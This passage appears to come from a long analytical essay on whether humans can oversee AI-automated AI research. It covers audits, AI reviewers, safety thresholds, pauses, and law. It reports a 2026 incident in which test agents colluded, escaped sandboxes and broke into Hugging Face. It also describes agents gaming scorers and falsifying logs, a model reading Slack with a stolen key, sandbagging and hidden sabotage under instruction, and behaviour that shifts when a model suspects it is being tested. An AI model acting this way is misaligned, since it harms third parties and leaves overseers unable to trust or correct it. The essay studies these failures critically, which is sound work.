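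In the earlier example of the data filter, the researcher approved 2,000 lines of code after reading a one-page summary. An auditor who asked her which examples the filter deleted would have found that she didn't know. But the auditors would first have had to choose that filter out of everything the company did that quarter.

### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a small sample of a company's research, but a small sample can reveal a widespread problem. Let p be the share of contributions whose teams would fail. A randomly chosen team passes with probability 1 − p, and n teams all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

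1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of all teams would fail an audit, the chance that 17 in a row pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, so 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding one, and 90 audits are needed to reach 99%. The table gives the number of audits needed at different failure rates. Bodkin and colleagues calculated all but the 1% row, which follows from the same formula.

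| Share of teams that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but they are unlikely to find the one team in a hundred that has lost track of something dangerous. To find that team, auditors have to rely on warning signs. A clean record is also limited evidence, because even if 16% of teams would fail, 17 random audits would all end in a pass about one time in 20.

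The formula holds only if auditors recognise every failure and failures are independent. If auditors notice only half the failures, a true rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding one. If failures cluster in a few teams, several audits of a good team reveal little about the rest of the company.

### Objections to the audits

**People could rehearse their answers.** Short notice makes this harder, and follow-up questions can expose someone who has memorised an explanation. There is also some evidence that supervised tests without AI can detect real skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce limits on AI use. Two users could produce equally good work with AI even if only one had learned from it. Yao compared the users' records with the entry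 lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice.

But everyone in a contest gets the same kind of problem, whereas an auditor has to judge answers about a unique piece of research. An auditor who is less expert than the team may not recognise a confident wrong answer, and one who depends on the company for income may prefer to overlook one. Bodkin and colleagues want a separate board to oversee the auditors and, ideally, someone other than the company to choose them.

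Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about 1,000 hours in total, plus 150 hours from the company's staff, not counting the auditors' initial training. At that rate, 90 audits in a quarter would take about eight auditors and 600 hours of staff time. This is a small amount of work for a company with thousands of employees, though people with the right expertise may be hard to find.

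The larger burden would be understanding the work. If agents produce eight times as much as before, researchers who want to be sure of passing must either spend far more time studying the output or ask the agents for less. The audits would therefore slow down any company that produces more than its researchers understand. Bodkin and colleagues intend this, but it also gives companies a reason to weaken the audits.

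**Rivals might not adopt the audits.** A company that holds back a model after a failed audit could lose customers to a rival that doesn't test whether its staff understand the work they approve. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, which would make audits easier to introduce, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues think binding rules for all competing companies would be the best answer. For now they propose only a voluntary trial, and a company that failed it would not have to stop anything.

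Nobody has yet run such a trial, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade. Bodkin and colleagues want two auditors to agree at least 90% of the time. They also acknowledge that if a trial found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to detect that they didn't.

Examiners can test the operators of a nuclear reactor because physicists understand how reactors work, but nobody understands large AI models that well. The audits would therefore expect contributors to understand a model's internal workings only as well as the rest of the industry does, since every team would fail a stricter test.

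Because of this exemption, a team might explain every line of its training program and every result, pass the audit easily, and still have no idea why the finished model sometimes lies. The audit standard could also fall if the whole industry came to understand its models less well. Comprehension audits can show that people know what they did to produce a model, which is often enough to repeat a step, undo it or find a mistake in it. But to learn what the model will do, they have to test it, and they increasingly need other AI systems to help.

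## Whether AI can be relied on to check AI

AI reviewers already find faults that skilled engineers miss. Anthropic uses Claude to review proposed changes to its code before they go in. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, before they reached users.

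This is a good result, because these bugs had already got past the engineers who wrote them and every check the company had at the time. Engineers also seem to trust the reviewer's findings. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that they mark fewer than 1% of them as incorrect. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. But a low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many faults the reviewer misses, and engineers may accept some findings without checking them.

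The other two thirds of the bugs would still have reached users. Suppose 30 serious bugs a year get past a company's engineers, and AI review cuts this to 20. If the company then produces eight times as much code with the same rate of bugs, 240 get past the engineers and 160 of those also get past the AI reviewer. To get back to 30, the reviewer would have to catch 87.5% of the 240. Users can therefore end up with more bugs than before, even if AI review improves every change.

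Anthropic could run this test only because the bugs had caused incidents that people noticed. A fault in training data or in a safety test may not cause an outage, so the company might never learn that its reviewer had missed it. Nobody knows what share of those faults the reviewer would catch.

The fuller records that AI workers leave have already proved useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators could read more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning during the attack. Human intruders rarely leave a comparable record. However, nobody was reading the transcripts while the attack was happening.

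### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent had to work alone and without access to the open internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities.

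Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have been impossible. Many of the agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on its servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded private code. No person had told them to do any of this.

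The timeline below draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop |
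| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Set off another alert at OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |

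Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI connected its own agents to it on 20 July, nine days after it began and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already revoked while investigating the break-in.

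The incident is weak evidence about whether AI monitors work, because OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, a model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's products would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so these results don't show how well the monitors would have handled an incident it hadn't anticipated.

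We can learn more from the incident about the people involved than about AI monitors. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm and the staff who responded correctly identified the cause, but the test continued. Leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp the significance of the message board, although others at the company had already seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A better AI monitor would have helped only if somebody had been willing to stop the test when it raised the alarm.

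OpenAI blamed the breach on the agents' cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also blamed its own failure to extend its safeguards to all internal tests. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few refused to take part, but most of those active on the board at the time joined in quickly because they thought it would help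 the group.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They had some material from late June, but the earlier incidents in training and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope. Most of what the public knows about how oversight failed therefore comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to investigate such questions too, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

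Other developers have had similar trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions security incidents in which other companies' models went beyond their assigned tasks after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated.

### Shared blind spots

Even when a monitor is running, it may miss the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, rereads its work and fixes the 80 it can recognise. A second copy of the same model might also recognise 80 of the original 100, yet find almost none of the 20 that remain, because those are the kind this model tends to miss. A weaker checker with different training would be more useful if it caught even ten of those 20.

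The Hugging Face investigation shows part of the problem. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and used roughly $400,000 of computing credit. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

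Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The model also made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Still, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without it.

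Three investigators formed this impression without another company's model to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with. The model may have misjudged the agents because it resembled them, or because it is bad at this kind of analysis regardless of the transcript's source. OpenAI's experiments also suggest the problem has limits, since one of its models recognised most of the dangerous actions that other OpenAI models had taken. Shared training evidently doesn't stop a model from recognising a break-in, but it may matter more for a subtle flaw in an experiment, where the checker has to notice that something is missing.

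### Satisfying the measure instead of the aim

Reward hacking does more damage when it goes unnoticed in training than in ordinary review. A reviewer who misses a shortcut in a finished program leaves the company with one faulty program, but an automated scorer that misses one during training rewards the model for it, making the model more likely to take the shortcut again.

OpenAI found cheating in the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. One agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common as training went on. The company tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. It adds that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, so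 it can be hard to say which ones count as cheating.

The agents in the July tests based their actions on what they predicted the scorer would check. Many already had the hidden text, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read about the benchmark online and predicted that the scorer would also check how they got the text, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find out more. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

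Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All were small trials and easy to spot, though the researchers could have missed subtler ones. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, but the disagreement matters because a checker's reliability depends on the accuracy of the record it reads.

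Developers can reduce this kind of cheating. After the incident, OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting but forbidden shortcut. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. OpenAI says it penalised cheating on other tasks during Astra's training but did not build any training tasks to target this test. This suggests that Astra learned something general about staying within its task, unless it could tell that the shortcut was planted as a test.

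### Recognising a test

If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for signs of this in Astra before its release. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about 51% of samples. At the next setting down, the figure was 41%, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5.

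In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were limited evidence about Astra's alignment because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

One remedy is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, both starting from the same point in a simulated workspace. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

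Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the improvement was not confined to tasks in which it openly suspected a test. But Astra may also have had suspicions it didn't write down, since the simulation was good but imperfect. When a model was shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while chance would be 50%.

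Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the targets might not be real. A model that attacks targets it thinks are fake is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real ones for fakes, as the models in the incidents at other companies did. The result is less alarming if Astra attacks only when the targets are fake.

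### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers detect much of this by reading what a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that this check had become less dependable with GPT-6 Astra. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage.

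Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning down. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, so misconduct that requires a lot of reasoning should still leave traces. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it would do so unprompted.

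OpenAI doesn't know why this happened. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Outsiders had worried about the architecture in particular. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that even if OpenAI goes no further with designs that make reasoning harder to read, others might. He asked the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

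The loss was somewhat expected. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Pachocki and several OpenAI colleagues co-authored a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

OpenAI replies that monitoring is one of several layers of protection. It considers the model's own alignment the most important layer, and in its tests Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors also read both the model's actions and its written reasoning, and the actions alone would reveal many kinds of severe misconduct. But if a model deliberately did poor work on AI safety research, its actions could look just like an honest failure. This is a serious gap if developers want to use AI for that research.

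The layers also depend on one another. OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned comes largely from tests, which are less informative if the model recognises them. OpenAI measures how often that happens by reading the model's reasoning. If the reasoning reveals less, the measured rate may be too low and the alignment results may look more reliable than they are. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, praises OpenAI's statements but says they seem to downplay how much monitorability has been lost. OpenAI concedes that if future models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

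### Whether faults pass from one model to the next

A model that helps build its successor could pass on an undetected fault through the training data, scoring code and tests it writes. For example, a model that has learned to report checks it never ran could write sample answers that teach its successor to do the same. It could also write a scoring program that accepts these reports as proof, and a release test that doesn't verify whether the checks took place.

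The test matters most, because a sound test could expose the fault however the successor acquired it. A harmless quirk may fade over later training, but a habit that earns reward because of a weakness in the scorer will probably grow stronger in each generation whose scorer has the same weakness.

Parts of this process have already happened. OpenAI saw a model rewarded for cheating in training, and the model then cheated in later tests. The model whose agents built the July message board had been in training while the earlier board existed, and had learned to improvise ways of communicating. In both cases, though, a single model carried a habit from its training into its later behaviour.

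One model's misconduct has also made another's attack easier, even though the second model hadn't inherited anything through training. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain control of the shared service.

Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence that one model can inherit traits from another. In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers that never mentioned them. A second model trained on those lists came to favour owls more too. Unwanted behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect generally required both models to have started from the same base model, as successive versions at one company sometimes do. It is particularly worrying for anyone who hopes to catch faults by reading the training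 data, because a person would have noticed nothing in the numbers.

It is not yet known whether this happens in the making of frontier models. Neither OpenAI's reports nor the outside investigation describes a fault that passed unnoticed to a later generation of models through AI-written data, code or tests. As a precaution, OpenAI has stopped training models derived from the one behind the attack, plans to filter AI-generated data that could introduce or reinforce bad behaviour, and will test models that it uses only as teachers for other models.

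There is better evidence that developers can keep a fault from recurring once they know about it. In a test that OpenAI designed after the July incident, agents found a message board with instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI knew what to look for, because agents had broken into another company and left a record of how they did it. A fault that changed only how a model wrote training data would cause no such incident. Somebody would discover that the fault had been passed on only if they noticed it in the successor and still had records showing which model wrote the data.

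## Whether developers and governments can slow or stop the process

Noticing a fault protects people only if someone is able and willing to stop the work. That could be the team running an experiment, the company's leaders or a government. They differ in what they can see and in what they would lose by stopping.

| What stops | Who decides | What they can see | What stopping costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
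| One run | Engineers and their managers | Logs, alerts and results as they arrive | Idle chips and a missed deadline |
| A company's programme | Executives and the board | What staff and monitors report to them | Revenue, investors' patience and part of the company's lead |
| An industry | Legislators, regulators and heads of government | Mostly what companies disclose | Economic growth and perhaps a lead over rival states |

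A team can usually stop a run with little loss, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts now sets out when staff should do so. But in June 2026, the staff who traced an alarm to the agents' message board advised letting that test continue.

Engineers also need to know that there is something to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

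### The thresholds companies set for themselves

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks describing what they will do when their models reach certain abilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model rated "High" for AI self-improvement requires strong protection against theft. A model reaches "Critical" if it can do AI research fully automatically, or if AI produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs.

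OpenAI has committed to stopping, but the commitment applies very late in the process, when few people may still understand the work well enough to decide when to restart. The company also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's threshold is lower. Its current policy sets two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company must see, or expect to see, its models improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time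 it reaches the threshold. Crossing the threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to take precautions, but not to stop.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company removed that pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This is reasonable up to a point, but a company without a lead is under the most pressure to cut corners, so the new policy is weakest when outsiders would most want Anthropic to hold back.

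Somebody also has to decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

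METR, quoted in The Indian Express, estimates that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

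If the best available measurement can't distinguish 1.5 from 2.8, a company judging whether it has reached 2 can honestly defend either answer. Anthropic makes that judgement itself and bears the cost of the precautions that follow.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026, but no threshold for automated research triggered any of the stoppages. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Some of the training stopped for two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

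OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

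OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its task during internal tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

So OpenAI can stop a large part of its programme and use the time well. In these cases a specific incident or test result had exposed the problem, the company had a list of things to fix, and it decided for itself when they were fixed. The pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if its researchers no longer understood how its models worked but the models showed no obvious misbehaviour. There might then be nothing to fix and no clear point at which to resume. The pauses also lasted about two weeks or less, which was too short to force the company to choose between safety and its place in the market.

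Anthropic has since accepted a longer delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has paused new frontier releases and postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until January 2027. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" and adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. The company wants to use the time to improve the model's security and alignment. No incident forced the delay, which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses.

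Delaying pretraining doesn't stop research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its staff use such models in their work. A pause in releases can also make outside scrutiny harder, because the models the public can test fall further behind those developers use to build the next generation.

It is too early to tell how much the delay will harm Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article from the website ZeroHedge, says that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, so they don't show how a rival would respond to a delay.

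### Why a company may not stop alone

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is an example of a familiar problem in game theory. Suppose two developers compete for business worth 100, and each chooses whether to race or to pace itself. If they make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe would cost each company 200, and its probability is 2% if both pace themselves, 10% if only one races and 20% if both race.

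If both pace themselves, each can expect 50 − (0.02 × 200), or 46. The table gives the results for every combination.

| | B paces itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces itself** | A gets 46, B gets 46 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Company A does better by racing whether company B paces itself (60 against 46) or races too (10 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 10, although both would prefer the 46 they would get if both paced themselves. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or greedy and each sincerely wishes the other would agree to slow down.

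An agreement that nobody can check doesn't solve the problem, because each company still gains by secretly breaking it. Now suppose that inspectors catch a company that breaks the agreement with probability d, early enough for the other company to start racing too. A cheat that gets away with it receives 60, and one that is caught receives 10. Cheating then pays less than keeping the agreement if:

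60 × (1 − d) + 10 × d < 46

This is true when d is greater than 0.28. With these numbers, inspectors don't need to catch most breaches for both companies to be better off keeping their word.

The answer depends on how much of the harm the companies expect to bear. If each company would lose only 50 in a catastrophe because most of the damage would fall on other people, inspectors would need to catch about 74% of breaches by the same calculation. Liability laws can reduce that figure by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. A third developer outside the agreement makes matters worse because it can take business from both companies while they wait.

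Real companies can also choose among many speeds, and they make that choice again every few months, which gives them more reason to cooperate than a single choice would. The example leaves out false accusations too. Inspectors who report a breach that didn't happen could restart the race by mistake.

### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

In July, a letter from more than 1,300 developers and corporate leaders, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for the means to slow AI development but not for an immediate slowdown. Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training.

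Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the second step would need the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which normally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.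 For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this commitment and agreed that the industry should pace itself. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Infobae observed at the time that Anthropic had agreed to let others watch it but had not promised to slow down alone. The later delay to Anthropic's next model partly answers this criticism.

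Evaluators embedded in AI companies would do the work of the inspectors in the example. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who sit among a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October.

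The terms for publishing evaluations have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. The embedded evaluators are supposed to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic may remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

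Even so, thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not showing evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, makes a related argument about METR's November assessment in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster. If he is right, full public disclosure could speed up the race it was meant to restrain. Evaluators who see everything and publish only their conclusions avoid that problem, as long as the public has good reason to trust them, but they still have no power to stop a run.

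In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter limit for itself. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, but exempts safety research.

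A fixed wait before each new model can be used slows a fast process more than a slow one. If each generation of models had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however quickly AI worked. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's three internal models finished training roughly five or six weeks apart. Staff could still have used each one for research before the next finished training if the wait had been 14 days, but not if it had been 60.

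But a limit on the number of generations doesn't limit how much each one improves on the last. Staff could keep using older models during the wait, and the company would have to judge whether a new model was advanced enough for the rule to apply. The company could also let the 14 days pass without studying the model.

### Which laws reach models used only inside a company

A law that applies only when a company releases a product may not cover the models that matter most to automated research, because companies may never release them.

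The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Providers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks from a model's development as well as from its use. But the Act's introductory text says these duties should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model used only for research falls within this exemption. Regulators could reply that building the next product is essential to providing it. Regulators can order a company to restrict a model's availability on the market or withdraw it, but such an order would not stop anyone from using the model in a laboratory outside Europe.

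California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. Officials can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the law doesn't let them halt research they consider too risky. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

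Under such laws, a government can learn that a company is taking a risk, but it relies on the company to describe that risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with the California law, separate from the policy it uses to govern itself. He fears that a less conscientious developer could easily produce a risk report that met every requirement and revealed little.

Amodei's proposal goes further than these laws. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing for risks including automated research. He also wants any federal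 law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause.

Critics disagree over whether this asks too little or too much. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. On the other side, Freedom Bunker quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Le Pogam also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules in their own favour. A regulator could certainly abuse the power to stop research, but that is a better reason to let courts review its decisions than to leave the power with unelected executives.

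### The Trump administration's case against binding limits

The US government has the most influence over the leading developers, and President Trump opposes slowing them down. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, AI will determine which country has the strongest economy and armed forces. A binding limit would restrain American companies that obey the law, but China could ignore it and take the lead, so the safest course for Americans and other democracies is to stay ahead.

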